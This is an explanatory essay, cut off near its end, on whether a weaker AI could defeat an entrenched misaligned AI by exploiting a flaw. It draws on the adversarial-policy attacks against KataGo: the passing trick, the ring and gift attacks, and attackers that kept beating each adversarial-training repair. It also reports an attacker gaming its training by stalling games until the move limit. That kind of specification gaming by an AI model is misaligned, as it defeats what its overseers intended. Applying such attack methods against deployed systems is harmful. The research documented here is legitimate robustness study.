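# Can a weaker agent beat a stronger AI by finding an exploit? Evidence from games, cyber intrusions and parasites

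## The question, and what "weaker" and "exploit" mean

In board games, computer security and biology, a weak party sometimes defeats a much stronger one by finding a specific flaw in it. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with the interests of the people it affects, has become entrenched, with control of enough computers, money and institutions that nobody can simply switch it off. Could a second AI that arrives later, and is weaker at nearly everything, still defeat the first by finding such a flaw?

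The incumbent is the AI that already holds power, and the challenger is the later, weaker one. An exploit is a way of winning that relies on a specific flaw in the opponent rather than on greater general skill. The kinds of flaws that make a bad incumbent beatable could also make a good one beatable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers a highly capable AI with good intentions that hostile states or a misaligned AI might still trick into acting against human interests.

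The case for the challenger rests on four premises:

1. Strong systems keep blind spots, however well they perform on average.
2. A weaker agent can find one of them.
3. It can use the flaw in time, before the incumbent repairs it or removes the challenger.
4. Using the flaw decides the contest.

Any of the four premises can be false while the others are true. The incumbent might have flaws that the challenger lacks the resources to find. The challenger might find a flaw, only for a routine update to remove it a week later. The exploit might work but disable only one of the incumbent's forty data centres. The argument needs all four premises to be true, and if each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of that would be 24%.

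The premise that an exploit decides the contest is easy to overlook because the rules of a game define what counts as winning. In chess, checkmate ends the game. Outside games, a successful attack may harm the victim without defeating it. The FAR.AI essay would count the problem of attacks on AI as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in a trade, or could divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided that they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of tricks. An incumbent that met this standard would still have flaws, but a challenger would lose to it. Some researchers expect advanced AI to stay exploitable in the more serious sense, while others expect it to repair itself. Their disagreement depends partly on this distinction between harming an AI and defeating it.

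### Strength on average and strength at worst

"Stronger" can mean stronger on average, against the opponents a system ordinarily meets, or stronger in the worst case, against the opponent best suited to beat it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

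Game theory has an exact measure of the worst case for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is what a player earns per game, on average, when both sides play perfectly. A best response to a player is whichever strategy does the most damage to that player. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition, which for a player in one seat amounts to:

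exploitability = value of the game − what the player gets against a best response

When the two seats differ, exploitability is averaged over both. A player with zero exploitability does at least as well as the value of the game on average, against any opponent. When both players have zero exploitability, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by switching strategies alone.

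In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for an average score of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 a game. Always throwing rock would average 0 and always throwing scissors −0.10, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.10. It would be zero only if the player threw each of the three a third of the time.

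The opponent in this example is a terrible player. It always throws paper, so anyone who notices can play scissors and win 1.00 a game. That makes it ten times as exploitable as the player it beats. A best response doesn't, by definition, have to be good at the game in general, so a weak challenger can win.

An agent can be much more exploitable than its ordinary match results suggest. Timbers and colleagues used a common reinforcement learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a small version of poker with a six-card deck. The agent lost 0.72 a game against a program that plays close to equilibrium. Against exact best responses it lost 4.78 over the two seats together, or about 2.4 a game, slightly more than a player choosing its actions at random would lose. The near-equilibrium program did not specifically target the agent's weaknesses, so it missed most of the available winnings.

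Exploitability has two drawbacks as a measure of what a challenger could do. First, it ignores how hard the winning strategy is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, since each has an opponent that always beats it. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, which probably matters more to the challenger. Second, nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a large game, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play. This is barely feasible for the simplest full-size form of two-player poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A failed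 attack is therefore only weak evidence that a program can't be exploited, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

### Elo ratings, and players who form a circle

The usual summary of average strength is the Elo rating, which chess federations and Go servers use. Each player has one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, set out the formula. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the predicted chance that the higher-rated player wins is

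1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 91%. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. With the common step size of 32, a favourite with a predicted 97% chance gains about 1 point for winning and drops about 31 for losing.

A rating system that gives each player a single number assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A is likely to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, when the real figure is always 0% or 100%. This is called non-transitivity, and it also occurs among serious players. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs: a version of DeepMind's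 AlphaGo that relied on its policy network (the part that proposes moves), a version that relied on its value network (the part that estimates who is winning), and an older program called Zen.

| Pairing | Elo's prediction for the first-named | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version against value version | 59% | 30% |
| Value version against Zen | 58% | 40% |
| Policy version against Zen | 67% | 100% |

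The value version beat the policy version, the policy version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version. The Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. No set of ratings could have predicted all three results, because each winner would need a higher rating than the program it beat, which is impossible when the wins form a cycle.

An exploit produces a much more extreme cycle of who beats whom. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against a superhuman setting of KataGo, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. By the formula, a 97% win rate puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. An amateur who usually beats the attacker would be rated even higher, and so should win at least 97% of games against a program far stronger than the best human professionals. This absurd conclusion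 comes from the assumption of transitivity.

The ratings can also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that ratings still settle on definite values when A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, but that those values change with how often each pair meets. An attacker would rise to the top of the table if it played only its victim and sink to the bottom if it played only amateurs. So "weaker" has meaning only relative to a specified field of opponents. For a challenger, the sensible reading is weaker against a broad field that includes the incumbent as one unusual member.

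Elo is still useful. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that the ratings predict results well even though data from real games violate the model behind them. Circles exist, but most pairs of players who meet are not in a drastic one.

Circles may become less common among the most skilled players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy share a shape that is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, where height is general skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity among players of that skill. The middle can be very wide, and the paper proves that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In the proof, the strategies identify each other through their early moves and then win or lose on purpose as the circle requires, so most of them are poor strategies that no human would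 play. If the hypothesis is right, style matters less near the top and the more skilled player wins.

If that held without exception, a challenger would need to be nearly as strong as the incumbent before any trick could help. In the idealised version of the model, skill comes in layers, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and circles exist only inside a layer. KataGo, the attacker and the amateur would then all have to share one layer, which hardly fits the idea of a layer of skill. Wang and colleagues cite the hypothesis as an expectation that their result contradicts. But Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that a training algorithm set up to beat a given set of opponents may produce a very weak strategy that does so, and they thought that circles cause much more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

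### Why training against oneself does not remove every flaw

The strongest game programs learn largely by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. In the simplest version, the program repeatedly looks for a change that beats its current self and adopts it. This would seem an ideal way to remove flaws, since the program always trains against an opponent of exactly its own strength.

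The procedure assumes that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this may not hold in a non-transitive game. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each choice beats the one before, but the learner ends up exactly as exploitable as when it began. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that if a sequence of best responses converges, it has reached an equilibrium, but convergence isn't guaranteed.

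Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, repairs the theory with a small change. Each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play instead of only its latest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the individual throws keep cycling, but their running average approaches a third each, which no opponent can exploit. The averages provably converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The idea also works with neural networks, at least on a small scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) found that a neural version approached equilibrium in Leduc poker, where standard reinforcement learning methods diverged.

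Go and chess should be easier for self-play than poker, because both players see the whole board. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. It warns about cycling and exploitable strategies only in games with hidden information and games that are not zero-sum. That account alone would suggest that a well-trained Go program has almost no exploitable flaws.

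But the proofs describe an idealised learner that finds true best responses and has as long as it needs. A real program has a finite budget and a network that can only approximate good play, and it visits only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Even a true best response has to play well only in the positions that arise against the current opponent. It can play badly everywhere else without losing a game, and the non-converging example in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* depends on bad play of this kind. Something similar plausibly happens in practice. Two copies of one program may avoid the same strange positions, so that neither learns to handle them and an opponent with different habits can exploit the weakness.

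Self-play still removes many flaws. Wang and colleagues expected it to have already found the easy exploits and made the program immune to them. The flaws left in a heavily trained incumbent are the ones that a vast amount of practice missed, so a challenger may need a search aimed at that particular system to find them.

### What would make a case good evidence

A weak party's victory supports the argument only if the party really was weak, and showing that takes matches against third parties as well. Wang and colleagues looked for a circle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. They also tracked how much computation the attacker used, because anyone can beat a program by training a similar one for longer, and they did not want to count that as an attack.

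The weaker agent also has to win by exploiting a flaw in the stronger one. Luck, surprise or a bad day for the favourite can produce an upset, but not a repeatable one. A high win rate over many games therefore suggests a flaw. So does a collapse in that win rate after someone fixes one specific flaw without changing the victim's general play.

The conditions of the Go attack are harder to match. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker gray-box access, meaning that it could run the victim's network on any input but could not see the weights. The victim was also frozen, so it did not learn or change during the attack. An incumbent might not allow that access, and it might adapt while under attack. It might also punish the first failed attempt, whereas an attacker can play a Go program as many times as it likes. Go players also take turns from an even start, so the attacker is behind only in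 skill. A challenger would also have less hardware, less money and fewer allies, and results from an even game can't show whether exploiting a flaw would make up for those disadvantages.

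## How a weak Go program learned to beat KataGo

The attack on KataGo grew out of an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took agents that other researchers had trained by self-play in simple physical contests, and trained a new opponent against each one. They called such an opponent an adversarial policy, an agent that uses only legal moves and is trained to make one particular victim play badly. In one contest, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

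Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of the time, and so did one that did nothing. The adversarial blocker won because of what the runner saw, not because it was good at blocking. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time.

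The method worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the kneeling robot, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the wrestlers had four legs.

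Wang and colleagues point out that these victims played below human level, and that in such games an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. More capable systems might not have had such flaws, so researchers needed a superhuman victim to test whether they did.

### Training an attacker against one victim

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Its number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. The team estimated that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

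The researchers kept most of KataGo's training method but replaced self-play with games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The researchers also changed the attacker's search. A program that looks ahead has to predict its opponent's replies. In self-play it can use its own network, because its opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker instead ran KataGo's network on each position it was considering and followed the network's reply. Its plans could therefore depend on KataGo's blunders, even ones no competent player would make.

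These predictions took little compute but were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search. Running the full search for every predicted reply would have multiplied the compute by KataGo's number of visits. Leaving out the search lost the attacker some games. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and had held a winning position in five of those nine. When the team let the attacker simulate part of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them.

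The attacker's network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. The team had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, so they couldn't start from a copy. They also thought a random start would encourage the attacker to explore for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just have become a better Go player.

But a random player almost never beats KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues probably ran into this problem when they trained a similar attacker against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of the victim, trained for 50,000 batches, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. They suspected that it never found a first win to learn from.

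Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. KataGo's training method also makes the network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the attacker could learn something even from a lost game. The team also trained the attacker on a curriculum, a series of ever stronger victims. For the attack that eventually beat superhuman KataGo, the first victim was an early KataGo network as small as the attacker's. Once the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. When it reached the latest one, the team increased the victim's search from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072.

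### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the captured stones are then removed. A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant and could have captured them. KataGo passed without removing those stones, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules in use, an area generally counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The attacker therefore scored its corner, while KataGo got no points for most of its territory because the attacker's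 stones were still there.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After its last move, its network put the chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a victory by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while passing might still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

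Finding this flaw took little skill. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. Banning early passes ended those losses. A little search also helped, since the attacker could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and 32 visits is well short of the superhuman level.

KataGo lost these games under scoring rules that it had trained on at least as often as any others, and its network receives the rules as an input. Many Go players would still call the wins a technicality. When people play, they agree at the end which stones are doomed and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then have won easily. Some observers suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following this human custom, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for playing in a more human way.

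This reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. But the exploit worked only because two passes permanently end a game of Go, and a challenger outside a game could hardly rely on such a rule.

The objection applies equally to the attack on AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues described in 2020. Their Go attacker learned to beat AlphaZero however much search AlphaZero used, although more search made the exploit slower to find. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full. AlphaZero's network predicted a certain win, both sides passed, and AlphaZero lost on the count. Timbers and colleagues note that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. Their best guess was that AlphaZero had met boards like these only at the very start of self-play and had later forgotten that such positions lose.

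According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 version of that work attacked a different copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Nobody has tested that copy against people, and the team's estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The AlphaZero results therefore leave some doubt about whether a weak attacker can beat a clearly superhuman program.

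### The ring of stones

With early passing banned, Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker using about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. It found a different exploit, which they call the cyclic attack.

The attacker first places a small group of stones that appear to be lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones form a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a second wall around the ring. Eventually it fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

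In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage by then. The attacker started its small inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, and the expert thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. KataGo didn't play them, and it couldn't recover in the remaining 109 moves.

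The attacker used 600 visits a move throughout. Its results against ordinary KataGo, without the ban on early passing, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

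The attacker won these games by capturing a large group of stones, which counts under any version of the rules, so the objection about a technicality doesn't apply. The team checked that the attacker wasn't winning through early passes. The attacker also won 95.7% of its games at 4,096 visits against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early.

### Why more search did not save KataGo

A program that searches far enough ahead will find the capture before it happens, and more search did help KataGo to some extent. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made the losing move against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

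The attacker, however, learned to set traps that took longer to close. The Go expert examined games from different stages of its training. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was beating KataGo playing without search by surrounding large groups, often not rings, while leaving many of its own stones open to capture. These traps usually closed within a move or two, and they almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, the attacker was mostly using the ring, but it still struggled against KataGo with search. It started to set longer traps and win consistently against victims with more search only towards 500 million steps, as the curriculum moved on to them.

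The expert also counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo used relatively little search and 8.4 when it used ten million visits. Seeing two moves further ahead takes much more search because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. The team gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had gone wrong at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

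This result is more encouraging for the challenger than the win rates alone. KataGo had far more computation for each move than the attacker, but it used much of it on lines of play that its network had evaluated incorrectly. Extra search helps less when the evaluations guiding it are wrong.

### What the network misjudged

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game it lost. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it swung wildly first. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed much more gradually.

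David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging a group of stones that forms a closed loop. Such groups are rare in normal play, so self-play would have given KataGo little practice with them.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by looking inside the network. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. In one pair, the only difference was that two neighbouring stones had swapped colours. The swap did not affect the score, which groups were safe or the best next move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake, not just the general oddness of the attacker's games.

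They then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Up to layer 25 of about 40, the two positions in a pair produced fairly similar activations. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a separate map of the board) differed across the whole board. When the ring was already broken in both positions, these channels showed nothing unusual. The channels also changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. The team warns that the problem may start in an earlier layer and become visible only at layer 26.

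### Beginners could beat the attacker

To test whether an ordinary player could beat the attackers, a member of the team who was a Go novice played both. The novice easily beat the passing attacker, and beat the ring attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also ran the ring attacker for a month on KGS, a public Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

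These tests put the attacker at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attacker often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

One of those versions was the small early network from the start of the curriculum. As the attacker got better at beating the latest KataGo, its win rate against this much weaker network fell. The Go expert didn't think the early network understood the danger. It played many cautious moves even when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. Stronger versions didn't waste moves this way, which normally makes for better play.

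Under the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, such circles are unlikely at KataGo's level of skill, but their experiments could not have detected this kind of attack. They tested Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and the ring attacker won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it has room to build the ring. For each game, they used about 1,000 players. These were standard search programs that differed in search depth and random choices, along with some that tried to lose, and none of the Go players had trained to beat a particular opponent.

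The hypothesis may still hold for players who are all trying to become good at Go in general. Games between two strong professionals, or two versions of KataGo, will probably produce few surprises. But a survey of ordinary players gives little idea of what an attacker that trains against a single victim might find, because the attacker needs only one strategy that beats that victim, however rare such strategies are.

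### Other programs, and a human attacker

To test whether other programs shared KataGo's flaw, the team ran the ring attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These rates are low, but the best human players almost never win a game against either program. The attacker's search also still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the other programs' better judgement and how much from the attacker's poor predictions.

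A person was much better at transferring the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the attacker's games and then tried the ring attack without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo unconnected with the team. Pelrine then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move.

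Pelrine followed a plan simple enough to remember: build the inner group, let the program surround it, close the outer wall, and make the capture certain before the program's evaluation changes. The capture decides the game only if enough of the rest of the board is also safe. Pelrine's wins show that the exploit is a general idea rather than a memorised sequence of moves, and that an attacker who understands it can adapt it to an opponent they have never trained against. They don't show that a beginner could do the same, because Pelrine was much better at Go than the program that discovered the attack.

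Other people have since used ring attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more strong programs, FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on a program that anyone can download and then use it on one that is closed to outsiders. A challenger could therefore prepare for an incumbent it can't practise against, provided that it could find or build a system with the same flaw. But these programs all play the same game, and KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned it in much the same way. An incumbent with a different design and different training might not share the flaws of any system the challenger could practise on.

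## Attempts to repair KataGo, and the new attacks that followed

David Wu and KataGo's other developers began to repair the ring flaw in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published an early version of their work. KataGo's network learns from self-play games run on computing time that volunteers donate, so the developers could correct a weakness by changing what those games contained. They wrote out positions in which a ring attack was already under way and started 0.08% of the self-play games from them. This is a mild form of adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games.

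The repair worked against the attack it was designed for. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits a move. When online players found other versions of the ring, the developers added those too, and the share of special games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Each gain in its win rate took more computation than it had against the unrepaired KataGo, and the team thought that much more adversarial training might plausibly make KataGo take too much computation to exploit.

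In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well repairs could protect KataGo. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes an ordinary player would avoid, and that nobody could beat without a great deal of computation. They also wanted extra search to correct any remaining errors quickly. Go seemed a promising game for this test because the best programs are far better than people and an attacker can only choose among legal moves. Novices can also defend against the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

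### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues first tested KataGo's own defence, which was to train on ring positions. By December 2023, this training had been running for a year. The team trained a new attacker against that month's network, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. They hoped it would find a different kind of exploit.

The new attacker found the gift attack, which depends on Go's superko rule. The rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. KataGo needlessly adds a stone, the "gift", that lets the attacker capture two of KataGo's stones at once. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it because that would recreate the position before the gift. The attacker has arranged the board so that this brings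 one of its own dead groups back to life, which badly damages KataGo's position.

This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits a move. The team estimated that the network was already superhuman at 64 visits. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule, and a human player in the same position would not offer them.

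The attack is important because it exploits a flaw unrelated to rings, which remained after a year of training on them. Training on enough ring positions might have finished the repair if the ring had been KataGo's only serious flaw. The ring training probably didn't create the other flaw, since Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions.

The gift attack was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched deeply. Finding it also took some supervision. Partway through training, the attacker learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the training software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The team counted these games as losses, which cut the share to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than losses, which cut it to zero.

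### Repairs that held until someone trained a new attacker

Tseng and colleagues also trained a second attacker, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. They trained it against newer KataGo networks as the developers released them. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. Inside the ring it built nearly the same shape every time. The team suspects the shape varied so little because adversarial training had left fewer versions of the attack that worked.

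In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, neither attack worked well. The team then trained a third attacker against the May 2024 network, and it found a larger, oblong ring that worked.

| Attack | Win rate against the network it targeted | Win rate after KataGo trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits (2022 network) | 0% at 32 visits (May 2023) |
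| Gift | 91% at 512 visits (December 2023) | 0% at 512 visits (May 2024) |
| Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023) | 3% at 4,096 visits (May 2024) |
| Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits (May 2024) | No result |

The larger-ring attack still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits a move. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training, because generating games against KataGo with that much search had come to take a lot of computation. A human expert could also carry out the attack by hand.

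An exploit prepared in advance can stop working while the challenger waits to use it. Attacks using the ring with the fixed inner shape went from winning most of their games to winning almost none within about five months. Each new success came from an attacker that had trained against the repaired networks. Exploits did carry over to older networks, and attacks using the larger ring beat several that KataGo's developers had released before May 2024. A challenger could therefore practise on a version of the incumbent newer than its target, but practising on an outdated one would be risky.

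The repairs also depended on someone reporting the attack. Wu could add gift positions because the researchers had told him about them, and KataGo lost nothing of value in the meantime. An incumbent that was decisively defeated the first time an exploit was used against it could not make such a repair.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could only repair flaws that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search for flaws too. Starting with the 2022 network, they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. During training, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker. It played the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

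Within each round, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current attacker, using 256 visits a move. The final defender also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, probably because games against them were still in its training data. But a ninth attacker, trained against this final defender, won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits a move and 42% when it used 65,536.

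An attacker's poor results did not always mean that the defender was robust. In the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds, the attacker did fairly badly against the defender it was training to beat, but the ninth attacker later beat all three of those defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had merely got stuck during training.

The defender also became worse at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games. The team had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify the experiment, so training against attackers may not explain the whole decline. Still, an incumbent that has to stay ahead of rivals might hesitate to accept even part of that decline.

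The team trained two more attackers to test the final defender against attacks from outside the nine rounds. One started from the same early version as the gift attacker, which predated the ring attack, and still learned a ring attack. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training no longer helped. The other won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against deep search.

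The original attacker learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at low search, and soon afterwards at high search. After nine rounds of defence, the two new attackers could beat KataGo only at low search, which is the best evidence in the defender's favour. A defender using 4,096 visits for every move would have been fairly safe from these two, though not from the ninth attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search a defended network needed to beat an attacker and how much it needed to beat an ordinary copy of itself. It needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat the copy, even though those attackers were far worse at Go. The repairs had made search more useful, but the networks still misjudged the positions that the attacks exploited.

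### Why training on one ring did not protect against the next

A person would see all the ring attacks as the same attack, because the defence hardly changes with the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. But each new variant could defeat a network that had trained on thousands of examples of earlier ones.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, Wu suggests that the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form a ring. His example concerns eyes, the empty points that a group surrounds. A group with two real eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. False eyes don't protect the group. Players can usually identify a false eye by checking whether the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. But when a group loops back on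 itself, two eyes that fail this test can still keep it alive. The network has seen few such groups, so it judges them like ordinary ones.

More training examples help with the positions they cover, but there are too many kinds of position to cover them all. Two groups trying to capture each other may have different numbers of empty points beside them, some of them shared. The size of their eyes also matters, and three or four groups may be involved at once. Wu expects that some combination will always be missing from the training data, and that a large enough ring in such a position will still fool the network. He says people can often understand the idea after a few examples.

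A defender can therefore block a known attack with relatively little computation but can't count on the repair to stop a close variant. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them, but the attacker needed only one variant that worked. Tseng and colleagues think the balance currently favours attackers. They also think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers find a way to generate them with much less computation. The experiments don't show whether attackers would eventually run out of new variants.

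### Whether the type of network was to blame

The ring attack worked against many Go programs, which suggests a common cause. One candidate was the convolutional neural network, which KataGo and the other open programs used and the closed ones probably used too. In a purely convolutional layer, the result for each point on the board depends only on nearby points, so information must pass through many layers to cross the board. KataGo partly avoids this limit by also combining information from the whole board within a layer. Wu had proposed that a convolutional network learns a local method of judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large groups.

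If the hypothesis were right, a program with a different type of network might not have the flaw. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network whose layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch on self-play games, using a method similar to KataGo's, so that it would not inherit mistakes from a convolutional program. The transformer won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits a move.

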